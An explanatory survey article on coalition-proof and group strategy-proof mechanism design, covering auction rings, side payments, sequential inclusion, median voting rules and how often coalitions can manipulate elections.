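# Coalition-proof and group strategy-proof mechanism design

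## What does it mean for a mechanism to resist coalitions?

Mechanism design, a field of economic theory and now also of computer science, studies how to write the rules of a collective decision when the participants hold information the rule-writer lacks. A government that auctions radio spectrum does not know what a licence is worth to each telephone company, and a city that assigns children to schools does not know which schools the parents prefer. They have to ask, and people who can foresee how their answers will affect the result may answer untruthfully. A *mechanism* is a rule that maps participants' reports or actions to an outcome and, if money is involved, to payments.

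Most guarantees in mechanism design concern one participant who misreports while everyone else's reports stay fixed. Group strategy-proof and coalition-proof mechanism design is the study of which guarantees still hold when several participants coordinate their reports. Such groups are common. *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (Graham and Marshall, 1987) cites a retired auctioneer who in forty years had never attended an auction without a "ring", a group of bidders who had agreed not to compete with one another.

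A participant's *type* is their private information, usually their preferences or their value for a good. The *preference domain* is the set of types the designer treats as possible. A *social choice function* assigns an outcome to every profile of types, one type per participant. If a mechanism asks participants for their types and they answer truthfully, its outcome rule is itself a social choice function, and the literature often uses "mechanism" and "social choice function" interchangeably. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if no single participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A *coalition* is any non-empty set of participants who choose their reports jointly.

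Whether strategy-proof mechanisms exist depends heavily on the domain of allowed preferences. *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2017) starts from the theorem that Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three alternatives can win, a voting rule is either dictatorial or open to manipulation by a single voter. The usual way to avoid this result is to restrict the domain. Suppose the alternatives lie on a line, and each voter has an ideal point and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it on either side. Preferences are then *single-peaked*, and choosing the median ideal point is strategy-proof. Auctions rely on a different restriction, that each bidder cares only about what they themselves get and pay.

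### Three bidders and one object

In a second-price auction, every bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins the object and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value the object at 10, 8 and 3. If they all bid their values, bidder 1 wins, pays 8 and makes a profit of 2. Bidders 2 and 3 get nothing and pay nothing.

No bidder in a Vickrey auction can do better alone by bidding untruthfully. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) proves Vickrey's 1961 theorem using the fact that the winner's own bid never affects the price. Suppose a bidder has value $v$ and the highest bid among the others is $b$. If $b$ is below $v$, a truthful bid wins at price $b$. Any other winning bid gives the same profit, and a losing bid forgoes $v-b$. If $b$ is above $v$, a truthful bid loses and earns zero, while a bid high enough to win brings a loss of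 $b-v$. A truthful bid is therefore never worse than any alternative, so the auction is strategy-proof.

Now suppose bidders 1 and 2 agree that bidder 2 will bid 3 instead of 8. Bidder 1 still wins but pays 3, which saves 5 and raises the profit from 2 to 7. Bidder 2 would have lost anyway, so it gives up nothing. If bidder 1 then gives bidder 2 a payment of 2 from the 5 saved, both are strictly better off, and the seller receives 5 less. As Graham and Marshall point out, a ring gains only if it includes the two bidders with the highest values. Bidders 1 and 3 would still face the bid of 8, and bidders 2 and 3 would have to beat a bid of 10.

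Whether the auction has resisted the coalition of bidders 1 and 2 depends on the definition of resistance. Definitions in the literature differ on four points: whether every member must gain, whether members can pay one another, whether the agreement must hold without enforcement, and what the members know about each other's types.

### Must every member gain?

Write $\theta$ for the profile of true types, $\theta_C$ for the types of the members of a coalition $C$, and $\theta_{-C}$ for everybody else's. Let $f$ be the mechanism, and let $u_i(x,\theta_i)$ be the utility that participant $i$ with type $\theta_i$ draws from outcome $x$, payments included. Then $f$ is strategy-proof if, for every participant $i$, every profile $\theta$ and every misreport $\theta_i'$,

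$$u_i\big(f(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(f(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big).$$

It is *weakly group strategy-proof* if there is no profile $\theta$, coalition $C$ and joint misreport $\theta_C'$ such that

$$u_i\big(f(\theta_C',\theta_{-C}),\theta_i\big)\;>\;u_i\big(f(\theta),\theta_i\big)\quad\text{for every } i\in C.$$

It is *strongly group strategy-proof* if there is no $\theta$, $C$ and $\theta_C'$ such that

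$$u_i\big(f(\theta_C',\theta_{-C}),\theta_i\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(f(\theta),\theta_i\big)\quad\text{for every } i\in C,$$

with strict inequality for at least one member. A coalition may have a single member, so the strong property implies the weak one, and the weak one implies strategy-proofness.

The second-price auction is weakly group strategy-proof. Truthful bidders never get a negative payoff, so a coalition member can gain strictly only by winning the object. Since there is only one object, a coalition in which every member gains can have only one member, and strategy-proofness means that no bidder can gain by misreporting alone. But the auction is not strongly group strategy-proof, because bidder 2 can underbid so that bidder 1 gains 5 and bidder 2 loses nothing.

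Other strategy-proof rules fail even the weak test. In an example from Barberà and colleagues, three voters elect members to a club from candidates a, b and c, and a candidate needs two votes to get in. One voter likes a and b, another b and c, and the last a and c, but each would rather admit nobody than all three. No voter can gain by misreporting alone. But sincere votes admit all three candidates, and every voter would be strictly better off if they all handed in blank ballots.

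Both properties can be restricted to small groups. A mechanism is *k-group strategy-proof*, weakly or strongly, if it meets the corresponding condition for all coalitions of at most $k$ members. At $k=1$ both versions reduce to strategy-proofness, and when $k$ equals the number of participants they are the full notions. The auction fails the strong version even at $k=2$. A designer might settle for a small $k$, reasoning that large conspiracies are hard to organise, and sometimes a small $k$ gives as much protection as the full notion. *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (Root and Ahn, 2020) studies the assignment of objects to people with strict preferences over their own objects. In that setting, by a theorem of Alva's, some pair can profitably deviate whenever any coalition can.

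Weak and strong group strategy-proofness differ only because of indifference. When voters choose one common outcome and nobody is indifferent between any two alternatives, a coalition member who does not lose from a change of outcome must gain, so the two properties coincide. With private goods, indifference is everywhere. Bidder 2, for example, does not care whether the winner pays 8 or 3. Indifference can also arise in voting. *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* (2026) adds to the single-peaked domain voters who do not care about the outcome at all. Some rules on this larger domain are weakly group strategy-proof and can select every alternative, but are still inefficient because one voter would gain from a change that nobody else minds. Root and Ahn observe that the strong property rules this out. If some attainable outcome were better for one participant and worse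 for none, all the participants together could send the reports that produce it.

Whether to require the weak or the strong version depends partly on how we expect people to behave. *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability* (2023) defends the weak version on the ground that when every member strictly gains, nobody's incentive to join is in doubt. This is reasonable for bidder 2, who has no reason of their own to help. But it offers the seller little reassurance, because a friend, a business partner or somebody expecting a favour in return will help if they lose nothing by it.

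The term "group strategy-proof" means different things in different papers. Feng and Coreno (2026), in *Breaking Ties among Equals*, use it for the strong property, as do Root and Ahn, while *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability* uses it for the weak one. *Strong Observable Substitutability and the Cumulative Offer Mechanism* (2026) notes that there are two standard definitions and takes the weaker. The adjectives are reversed when authors describe manipulation. In *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (2022), a rule is *strongly* group strategy-proof if it is immune to *weak* manipulation, because a manipulation that need only benefit one member is easier to find and harder to exclude.

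### Can members pay one another?

Neither property accounts for side payments, which are money passed between members outside the mechanism. Once bidder 1 can pay bidder 2, only the pair's total profit matters, and here the misreport raises it from 2 to 7. Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, therefore call a mechanism *t-truthful* if no coalition of at most $t$ members can raise the sum of its members' utilities by misreporting.

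Goldberg and Hartline also show that a strongly group strategy-proof auction can offer little protection against collusion when bidders can bribe each other. Suppose that, with a small probability $\varepsilon$, a second-price auction is replaced by a lottery. The lottery offers the object to a randomly chosen bidder at a random price, and that bidder buys if their sealed bid is at least the price. Bidder 2 now strictly loses in expectation by lowering the bid from 8 to 3, since the lottery might offer bidder 2 the object at a price between the two. The new auction is therefore strongly group strategy-proof in expectation against coalitions that choose deterministic bids. But with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, bidder 2's expected loss is below 0.02, while bidder 1 still expects to save about 4.95, so any bribe between these amounts restores the collusion. Goldberg and Hartline conclude that the modified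 auction is hardly more resistant than the original.

A coalition can sometimes make all its members strictly better off by randomising their bids, without side payments. Suppose bidders 1 and 2 each draw a bid at random between 3 and 4. Each wins half the time and pays less than 4, so bidder 1 expects a profit of more than 3 and bidder 2 more than 2, compared with 2 and 0 from honest bidding. (Goldberg and Hartline make the same point with values of 10, 9 and 1.) The second-price auction is therefore weakly group strategy-proof against coalitions that choose fixed bids, but not against coalitions that may randomise.

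Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025) consider an even stronger form of collusion in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*. They treat the colluding bidders as a single entity whose members share information, pay one another and reallocate the objects among themselves after the sale. They regard t-truthfulness and group strategy-proofness as weaker requirements that researchers adopt because resisting this form of collusion is so hard.

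### Must the agreement hold without enforcement?

Courts seldom enforce an agreement to rig an auction, so it matters whether the members want to keep it. In the running example they do, because bidder 1 still bids 10, and bidder 2, who promised to bid 3, could win only by paying 10 for something worth 8. But under the random scheme, a bidder who knows that the partner will bid no more than 4 does better to break the agreement and bid their full value, which wins for certain. If both reason this way, they return to honest bids.

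The outcome is different in a first-price auction because the winner pays their own bid. To profit from bidder 2's withdrawal, bidder 1 must lower their bid to just above 3, and bidder 2 can then break the promise, bid 4 and make a profit of 4. Robinson (1985), in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, similarly found that cartels are stable in open ascending auctions but unstable in sealed-bid first-price auctions. Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, showed that a cartel that cannot control its members' bids can still end all competition among them at a second-price auction, but not at a first-price one.

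If a designer needs to worry only about self-enforcing agreements, a condition weaker than group strategy-proofness is enough. Barberà and colleagues call a profitable joint misreport *credible* if no single member would gain by departing from it, and they look for rules that need only be immune to credible misreports. The blank ballots in the club election are a credible misreport, since a voter who departs from the agreement alone casts only one vote and a candidate needs two.

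Game theorists draw the same distinction between equilibria. A *strong Nash equilibrium* is a strategy profile in which no coalition can make all its members better off by jointly changing their strategies. A *coalition-proof Nash equilibrium* rules out such a deviation only if it is itself safe from further deviations by the coalition's own members. A mechanism that asks agents to report their types is weakly group strategy-proof exactly when truthful reporting is a strong Nash equilibrium at every profile of types.

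### What do members know of each other's types?

The formal definitions above cover every profile $\theta$ and let the coalition's misreport depend on the whole profile. In effect, they assume that coalition members know everyone's type, which real bidders do not. If bidder 1 offers to pay 2 to any serious rival who stands down, bidder 3 has an incentive to pose as a serious rival to collect the payment.

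Graham and Marshall describe how a ring can deal with this. An outside agent, the ring centre, pays each member a fixed sum before the sale and collects sealed reports of their values. The member with the highest report goes to the auction as the ring's only serious bidder. If that member wins, they pay the centre the second-highest report in the ring minus the auction price, provided this is positive. With bidders 1 and 2 in the ring, bidder 1 pays 3 to the seller and 5 to the centre. Bidder 1 would pay the same total, 8, in the honest auction, so members have no more reason to lie to the centre than they had to lie to the seller. The 5 the seller loses goes towards the fixed payments, which are set so that the centre breaks even on average.

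Collusion of this sort has to satisfy its own incentive constraints, and some definitions of resistance include this requirement. *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices* (Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick, 2024) studies auctions in which users bid for space on a blockchain, and counts only collusion that is incentive-compatible and worth joining for every participant. In a mechanism that runs over many periods, the designer must also specify what the coalition learns and when. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (2025) lets a coalition of all players but one know the remaining player's past types, but not the current one, when it chooses its reports.

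Bidders' ignorance does not always help the seller. Suppose bidders 1 and 2 agree, before either knows their own value, that the one with the lower value will drop out. If they later determine honestly who that is, both gain on average and neither needs to pay the other, because not knowing who will win serves the same purpose as the random bids.

The table sets the main notions against the four questions. Each row describes the deviations that a mechanism, or an equilibrium, has to withstand.

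| Notion | Who must gain? | Payments between members? | Must the agreement hold without enforcement? | What do members know of others' types? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly group strategy-proof | Every member | No | No | Everything |
| Strongly group strategy-proof | At least one, and none may lose | No | No | Everything |
| k-group strategy-proof | As in the weak or the strong version, with at most k members | No | No | Everything |
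| t-truthful | The coalition in total, with at most t members | Yes | No | Everything |
| Strong Nash equilibrium | Every member | No | No | Everything |
| Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium | Every member | No | Yes, against any subgroup of members | Everything |
| Resistance to incentive-compatible rings | Each member must expect at least as much as by staying out | Yes | Yes, against any single member | Only how likely each value is |

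## When does protection against individuals already protect against groups?

Two voters decide which of two candidates, a and b, to admit to a club. Each may vote for one, both or neither, and a candidate needs only one vote to be admitted. From best to worst, voter 1 ranks the outcomes as a alone, nobody, both, b alone. Voter 2 ranks them as b alone, nobody, both, a alone. If they vote sincerely, both candidates are admitted, but both voters would prefer to admit nobody and can do so by submitting blank ballots.

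Neither voter could have gained alone. Voter 1 is better off with a in the club and worse off with b in it, whatever happens to the other candidate, so voter 1 acting alone can never do better than to vote for a and against b. Such preferences are called *separable*. Barberà (2008) uses the example in *Group strategy-proof social choice functions* to show that a voting rule can be strategy-proof on separable preferences without being weakly group strategy-proof.

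When preferences are single-peaked, every strategy-proof rule is also weakly group strategy-proof. In *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (2010), Barberà, Berga and Moreno proposed a condition on preferences, called sequential inclusion, to explain why this holds for some preference domains but not others.

### Sequential inclusion

Suppose that truthful reports produce the outcome $z$, and let $S$ be the set of participants who strictly prefer some other outcome $y$. Let $L_i(z)$ be the set of alternatives that participant $i$ finds no better than $z$, which economists call the lower contour set of $z$. Let $\bar L_j(y)$ be the set of alternatives that $j$ finds strictly worse than $y$. For two members of $S$, write $i \to j$ if

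$$L_i(z)\subseteq \bar L_j(y).$$

That is, $j$ prefers $y$ to everything that $i$ likes no better than $z$. A profile satisfies *sequential inclusion* if, for every pair $y,z$, this relation is complete and acyclic on $S$. Complete means that any two members are related in at least one direction. Acyclic means that no cycle exists in which each member is related to the next but the next is not related back. Every group drawn from $S$ therefore has a member $i$ with $i\to j$ for every other member $j$. The theorem is that if every profile in a domain satisfies sequential inclusion, every strategy-proof rule on that domain is weakly group strategy-proof.

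The proof splits the joint lie into individual ones. Suppose a coalition can replace $z$ by $y$ and all its members strictly gain. They switch from the truth to their agreed misreports one at a time, beginning with a member $i$ who is related to all the others. Since $i$ cannot gain alone, the new outcome $z'$ is no better for $i$ than $z$. By the inclusion, every remaining member likes $z'$ less than $y$. The argument then repeats for the remaining members, with $z'$ in place of $z$ and one of them switching next. Eventually a single member is left, who faces an outcome worse than $y$ and can obtain $y$ by misreporting, which strategy-proofness rules out.

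The argument requires the coalition to have a last member, so it works only for finite coalitions. *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* allows infinitely many voters and therefore assumes weak group strategy-proofness instead of deriving it.

With single-peaked preferences the condition is easy to check. If $y$ is to the left of $z$, anyone who prefers $y$ has an ideal point to the left of $z$. The set $L_i(z)$ of alternatives that such a person $i$ likes no better than $z$ then consists of $z$, everything to its right, and everything up to a cutoff to the left of $y$. Only the cutoff varies between people, so these sets are nested. If $L_i(z)$ lies inside $L_j(z)$, then $i\to j$, because $j$ likes everything in $L_j(z)$ no better than $z$ and therefore less than $y$. So any two members are related, and the order of the cutoffs rules out cycles.

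The club election fails the condition's first requirement. Let $y$ be "nobody" and $z$ be "both". Voter 1 likes only "both" itself and "b alone" no better than "both". But "b alone" is voter 2's favourite, so it is not among the outcomes that voter 2 likes less than "nobody". Voter 1 is therefore not related to voter 2, nor, by symmetry, is voter 2 related to voter 1. If voter 1 first hands in a blank ballot, the club admits b alone, and voter 2 no longer has a reason to follow. The voters therefore need a way to enforce their agreement, unlike the three voters who handed in blank ballots in the earlier club election.

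Sequential inclusion is a condition on each profile separately, so it still holds when the designer rules out further preferences. Barberà notes that it also holds for single-dipped preferences, where each person has a worst point on the line and likes alternatives more the further they are from it, as residents might when a town picks a site for a waste dump. In the version for small groups, if the relation is complete and has no cycle of $k$ or fewer members, every strategy-proof rule is weakly $k$-group strategy-proof.

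### Few outcomes and rich domains

Sequential inclusion always holds when there are at most three alternatives. Let $w$ be the third alternative. For each member of $S$, the set $L_i(z)$ is either $\{z\}$ or $\{z,w\}$. A member whose set is $\{z\}$ is related to everyone, since everyone in $S$ likes $z$ less than $y$. Two members whose sets are $\{z,w\}$ both like $w$ no better than $z$, and therefore less than $y$, so they are related to each other. The club election has four outcomes, and no strategy-proof rule with fewer than four could have failed in this way.

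Barberà also reports a theorem for larger numbers of outcomes. It applies to rules that have $k$ possible outcomes and depend only on how participants rank those outcomes. If no coalition of up to $k-2$ members can manipulate such a rule, no larger coalition can either. With four possible outcomes, a designer therefore has to check only individuals and pairs.

The universal domain, in which participants may hold any preference at all, contains the two club voters and so violates sequential inclusion. Strategy-proof rules on it are nevertheless weakly group strategy-proof, and the reason is a weaker condition, *indirect sequential inclusion*. Where a profile fails the original test for some $y$ and $z$, the domain must offer the members of $S$ substitute preferences with three properties:

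- each member still prefers $y$ to $z$;
- each member ranks $z$ strictly above everything that $z$ previously matched or beat;
- the relation $\to$ is complete and acyclic for $y$ and $z$.

A strategy-proof rule still chooses $z$ when a member adopts the substitute preference. Suppose it chose some $w$ instead. Then $w$ is no better than $z$ under the old preference, since otherwise the member could have gained by reporting the substitute. The substitute therefore ranks $z$ strictly above $w$, so a member who really held it would gain by reporting the old preference, which strategy-proofness rules out. Since the rule still chooses $z$ and the coalition still wants $y$, the one-at-a-time argument applies, with new substitutes at later steps if needed.

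On the universal domain, a preference that puts $y$ first and $z$ second always works as a substitute. The club voters have no such substitute, because a voter with separable preferences who likes "nobody" best must dislike each candidate and therefore rank "both" last. Still, the equivalence on the universal domain has little practical value, since by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem the only strategy-proof rules there are dictatorships and rules with at most two outcomes.

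Sequential inclusion also has a partial converse. If all strategy-proof rules are weakly group strategy-proof on a domain and on each of its subdomains, then every profile in the domain satisfies sequential inclusion. The subdomains must be included because strategy-proofness and weak group strategy-proofness can be equivalent on a domain but not on its subdomains. For example, they are equivalent on the universal domain but not on the subdomain of separable preferences. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019) therefore call their conditions "almost necessary" in *Arrow on domain conditions*.

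Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2007), in *On the Equivalence of Coalitional and Individual Strategy-Proofness Properties*, instead require the domain to contain enough preferences. On domains that are rich in their sense, strategy-proofness is equivalent to modified strong positive association. Suppose a rule chooses $x$, and one participant's preference changes so that $x$ now strictly beats every other attainable alternative it used to match or beat. The property requires the rule to keep choosing $x$. Strategy-proofness implies this property on any domain, by the argument just given for substitutes.

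Suppose a coalition could change the outcome from $z$ to $y$ by misreporting its members' preferences. Suppose also that each member has an admissible preference that ranks $y$ first and ranks $z$ strictly above everything that $z$ matched or beat in the member's true preference. If the members switch to these preferences one at a time, the rule keeps choosing $z$ when they start from their true preferences and $y$ when they start from their false reports. Both sequences end at the same profile, where the rule cannot choose both outcomes, so the availability of these preferences makes the manipulation impossible.

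The two approaches suit different domains. Sequential inclusion still holds when preferences are removed from a domain, but richness may not, because the preference the argument needs may be among those removed. Le Breton and Zaporozhets also assume that all participants have the same set of admissible preferences, which excludes private goods. They apply their theorem to dividing a fixed budget among several public goods, and obtain a new proof of a slightly weaker form of an impossibility theorem by Zhou. They show that the domain is rich, use resistance to coalitions to narrow down the possible rules on a smaller domain, and then extend the result back to the original domain.

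A designer can also examine the rule instead of the domain. *Preference reversal*, a property Eliaz proposed in 2004, requires that whenever a rule chooses $x$ at one profile and $y$ at another, at least one participant prefers $x$ to $y$ at the first and $y$ to $x$ at the second. *Preference Reversal and Group Strategy-Proofness* (Berga and Moreno, 2020) proves that, with strict preferences, every rule with this property is weakly group strategy-proof on any domain. Suppose a coalition changes the outcome from $x$ to $y$ and all its members gain. Then somebody's reported preference must have reversed from $x$ over $y$ to $y$ over $x$. But outsiders did not change their reports, and every member preferred $y$ from the start, so no such coalition can exist.

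The converse also holds when there are at most three possible outcomes, but it fails with four. In the table below, each voter has two admissible rankings, listed from best to worst, and each cell gives the outcome.

| | Voter 2: z, y, x, w | Voter 2: y, z, w, x |
|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1: x, w, z, y** | x | w |
| **Voter 1: z, x, y, w** | z | y |

No individual or pair can manipulate this rule. Yet the outcome changes from x to y between the top left and bottom right cells, although voter 1 prefers x to y in both and voter 2 prefers y to x in both. (Berga and Moreno print the two columns in the opposite order, which would let voter 2 manipulate.) Preference reversal is therefore a convenient sufficient test, but groups may still be unable to manipulate a rule that fails it. *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* gives a weaker version that is equivalent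 to weak group strategy-proofness. It requires that when the outcome changes, somebody whose report changed liked the old outcome at least as much as the new one.

### Medians on a line and in several dimensions

The best-known rules for single-peaked preferences are medians. Moulin proved in 1980 that a rule on a line that treats $n$ voters alike is strategy-proof exactly when it selects the median of their $n$ ideal points and $n+1$ fixed points, called phantom voters. With three voters and two phantoms at each end of the line, the rule selects the ordinary median of the ideal points. With three phantoms at the left end and one at the right, it selects the leftmost ideal point. The average of the ideal points is efficient, as Barberà and colleagues note, but it is not strategy-proof, because a voter can pull it towards their own ideal point by exaggerating.

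All of Moulin's rules are weakly group strategy-proof. Suppose the outcome is $m$ and a coalition wants to move it to the left. It can do so only if someone with an ideal point at $m$ or to its right reports a point to the left of $m$. That person prefers $m$ to everything on its left, so they have no reason to join.

This argument requires all voters to see the alternatives along the same line. Barberà and colleagues cite a result by Penn, Patty and Gailmard that group strategy-proofness cannot be achieved if each profile is single-peaked along some line but the line may differ between profiles. However, not every voter needs an ideal point. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) studies groups in which some members have a best point and others a worst one. Every strategy-proof rule in this setting is also group strategy-proof and works in two steps.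 It first uses the reported best points to narrow the choice to at most two alternatives, then uses the reported worst points to help decide between them.

When alternatives differ in several dimensions, a designer can take the median of people's reported ideals in each dimension separately. This rule remains strategy-proof if each person prefers any alternative that lies closer to their ideal in every dimension. But a group can now gain by misreporting together, with each member accepting a worse outcome in one dimension in exchange for a better one in another.

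Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl have to agree when a meeting starts and ends, and the rule takes the median proposed start and the median proposed end. Anna would like 12:00 to 15:00, Ben 10:00 to 17:00 and Carl 10:00 to 15:00, so truthful proposals give 10:00 to 15:00. Anna cares mostly about starting late and Ben mostly about finishing late. If both propose 12:00 to 17:00, they get those times, which both prefer. Ben had to propose a later start than he wanted in order to move the start, and Anna compensated him by proposing a later end than she wanted. On a line, someone would also have to make a concession like Ben's to move the median, but there would be no second dimension in which to compensate them.

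In *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, Yu (2026) studies rules that choose an interval using only the participants' ideal intervals. Yu assumes that a person prefers one interval to another if each of its endpoints lies between the corresponding endpoints of the other interval and the person's ideal. Every weakly group strategy-proof rule is then one of two kinds. One kind fixes the start or the end in advance and lets people vote on the other endpoint, which reduces the problem to choosing a point on a line. The other kind uses only one participant's report. With two or more participants, no rule is at once efficient, weakly group strategy-proof and anonymous, meaning that it ignores who submitted which report.

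When the number of participants $n$ is odd, a designer who requires only strategy-proofness can still have an efficient and anonymous rule, and the median rule is the only one. It is efficient because any change from the median meeting hurts at least one person. For a meeting that starts and ends later, at most $(n-1)/2$ people want the later start and at most $(n-1)/2$ want the later end, so at least one of the $n$ people wants neither and would lose from the change. The same count works in every other direction, and Anna and Ben's manipulation, for example, hurts Carl.

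No such rule exists for an even number of participants. Suppose one person wants a meeting from 9:00 to 17:00, another wants it from 12:00 to 13:00, and the rule takes the earlier start and the earlier end. The meeting then runs from 9:00 to 13:00, although both might prefer a meeting from 12:00 to 17:00, the first because they care most about a late finish and the second because they hate early starts.

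The counting argument fails in three dimensions even for odd $n$, because up to $3(n-1)/2$ people may have a complaint in some dimension. In the earlier club election with three candidates, for example, each candidate displeased a different voter.

### A general theorem for private goods

Private goods require different conditions because indifference is common with them. In *Group Strategy-Proofness in private good economies*, Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2016) observe that many well-known rules for matching, dividing goods, sharing costs, allocating houses and running auctions are group strategy-proof as well as strategy-proof. They trace this to a common structure and prove that a strategy-proof rule is weakly group strategy-proof if the domain is rich and the rule is respectful and jointly monotonic.

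"Rich" means something different here than in Le Breton and Zaporozhets. Suppose a participant receives $a$ when everyone is truthful and would receive the better assignment $b$ after a joint lie. A rich domain must contain an intermediate preference that ranks the same assignments above and below $a$ as the true preference does, and ranks $b$ at least as high as both the true and the false preference do. *Respectfulness* requires that if a person changes their report without changing which assignments they rank above and below their own, and ends up with something equally good, the change does not affect anybody else. *Joint monotonicity* requires that when the members of a group all change their reports in ways that only raise their current assignments, none of them ends up worse off.

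These conditions support another argument that reaches the same profile by two routes. In the first, the coalition members switch one at a time from their true preferences to the intermediate ones. Strategy-proofness leaves each with something as good as $a$, and respectfulness leaves the others indifferent to the change. In the second, the members switch to the intermediate preferences from their false reports, and joint monotonicity ensures that each keeps something at least as good as $b$. Since both routes end at the same profile, each member would have to receive something no better than $a$ and at least as good as $b$, which is impossible.

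Respectfulness is weaker than non-bossiness, which requires that nobody can change another person's assignment without changing their own. The second-price auction violates non-bossiness, since bidder 2's low bid changed only what the winner paid, but it does not violate respectfulness. A bidder who values the object at 8 would rather buy it at 5 than get nothing, but one who values it at 3 would not, so bidder 2's change of report alters how getting nothing compares with other assignments.

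The theorem does not cover every strategy-proof rule for private goods. Barberà and colleagues cite the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms as strategy-proof rules that groups can manipulate. These mechanisms extend the second-price auction to more complex decisions by charging participants for the loss their presence causes others.

Later work replaced the conditions on the rule. *Group-Strategy-Proofness In Private-Good Economies: Revisited* uses a new interpretation of bossiness to derive conditions logically independent of those of 2016. They cover all the rules in the original paper, plus a family of generalised priority rules that the original conditions miss. Raghavan (2020), in *Influence in Private-Goods Allocation*, relates the pattern of influence among participants to whether strategy-proof rules resist group manipulation. Under mild restrictions, weak group strategy-proofness requires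 influence to be acyclic and to satisfy one of two further properties, which Raghavan calls positivity and preservation. In the second-price auction, influence at any profile of bids runs one way, because a loser can change what the winner pays, but a winner who keeps winning cannot affect the losers and so has nothing to offer them in return.

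## How easily, and how often, can a coalition of voters change an election?

The median rules resist manipulation by groups only because every voter's preferences are single-peaked along the same line, and few elections can guarantee this. If voters may rank the candidates in any order and at least three candidates can win, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. Dictatorships also resist manipulation by groups, since only the dictator can change the outcome and they already get their favourite.

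### Why only dictatorship survives

The proof is short if we use the earlier result that strategy-proofness implies weak group strategy-proofness on this domain. If every candidate can win under a strategy-proof rule, all the voters together could elect any of them. Weak group strategy-proofness therefore implies that the rule never elects a candidate when every voter prefers the same other candidate.

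Suppose the voters form two camps, C and D. Everyone in C ranks x first and y second, and everyone in D ranks y first and x second. Then x or y must win. Suppose x wins, and the members of D then move x to the bottom of their ballots. The winner is still x or y, because everybody prefers y to the remaining candidates. It cannot be y, because then D could have gained by submitting these ballots originally. So x wins, although x is now the worst outcome for everyone in D. They would gain from any other winner, so they cannot change the result by submitting different ballots. C can therefore force the election of x. If y had won at the start, the same argument would show that D can force the election of y.

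For any two candidates, either camp C can force the first to win or camp D can force the second to win. If there are at least three candidates, it follows that one camp can force any candidate to win. Suppose C can force x. Then D cannot force anyone else. Let w be any candidate other than x, and let z be a third. Since D cannot force z, C can force w.

Suppose a smallest coalition with complete control has more than one member. Divide it into two smaller groups, A and B, and let E be the voters outside it. Neither A nor B has control, so the complement of each does. E cannot be empty, since B would then be A's complement and have control. Any two of the three groups therefore have control together. Suppose A ranks the candidates x, y, z, B ranks them y, z, x, and E ranks them z, x, y, with all other candidates below these three. If x wins, B and E both prefer z and can force it. If y wins,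 A and E can force x, which both prefer, and if z wins, A and B can do the same with y. Some coalition can gain whoever wins, which contradicts group strategy-proofness. A smallest coalition with control therefore has one member, the dictator.

With only two candidates such a cycle of preferences cannot arise, and simple majority voting is group strategy-proof.

### How often does an opportunity arise?

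The theorem guarantees only that some voter can gain at some profile of preferences, and such profiles could be very rare. *The Geometry of Manipulation a Quantitative Proof of the Gibbard Satterthwaite Theorem* puts a floor under their frequency. Suppose that $q\ge 4$ candidates stand, that the rule treats them alike, and that one would have to change its outcome at a share $\varepsilon$ of all profiles to turn it into a dictatorship. Then a single voter can manipulate at least a share

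$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{10^4\,n^3q^{30}}$$

of the profiles. With 10,000 voters and four candidates this is less than $10^{-34}$, so the bound is of little practical use. For familiar rules the true frequency in a random electorate is far higher, around $1/\sqrt n$.

The square root comes from the size of the winning margin. If $n$ voters each toss a coin between two candidates, the lead is a sum of $n$ independent steps of $+1$ or $-1$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt n$. The race is seldom close enough for a coalition much smaller than $\sqrt n$ to change the winner, but nearly always close enough for a much larger one. Pritchard and Wilson (2009), in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, work this out for rules that award points according to a candidate's position on each ballot. They assume an *impartial culture*, in which voters are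 independent and every ranking is equally likely. The average score then grows in proportion to $n$, but the differences between candidates' scores grow only like $\sqrt n$.

Under plurality voting, each voter names one candidate. Suppose that, with 10,000 voters, candidate a receives 3,360 votes, b 3,330 and c 3,310, and that about half of c's supporters prefer b to a. If 31 of these vote for b instead, b wins with 3,361 votes and all 31 are better off. Each voter who switches closes the gap by one vote, so the smallest manipulating coalition is about as large as the winning margin. Pritchard and Wilson show that with $n$ voters and $m$ candidates, this margin is approximately $\sqrt{n/m}$ times the gap between the largest and second-largest of $m$ independent standard normal variables. In this example, $\sqrt{n/m}$ is about 58 and the average gap is 0.85, so the average margin is about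 49 votes. The same formula gives the chance that some coalition of a given size can manipulate the election.

| Members of the coalition | Chance that some coalition of this size can manipulate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 50 | 60% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 200 | more than 99% |

Under other ways of awarding points, the size of the smallest coalition changes but usually still grows with the square root of the number of voters. Under Borda's rule with three candidates, a first place earns one point and a second place half a point, so each manipulator can close the gap by only half a point. The smallest coalition then averages 85 voters. Under the anti-plurality rule, each voter votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest votes against them wins. Voters who prefer b to the winner, a, already don't vote against b, so they cannot improve b's score by lying. They can only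 shift votes from one of b's rivals to another, which cannot make b win if b has more than an average share of the votes against. With three candidates, the runner-up has more than that share half the time, and then no coalition of any size can manipulate.

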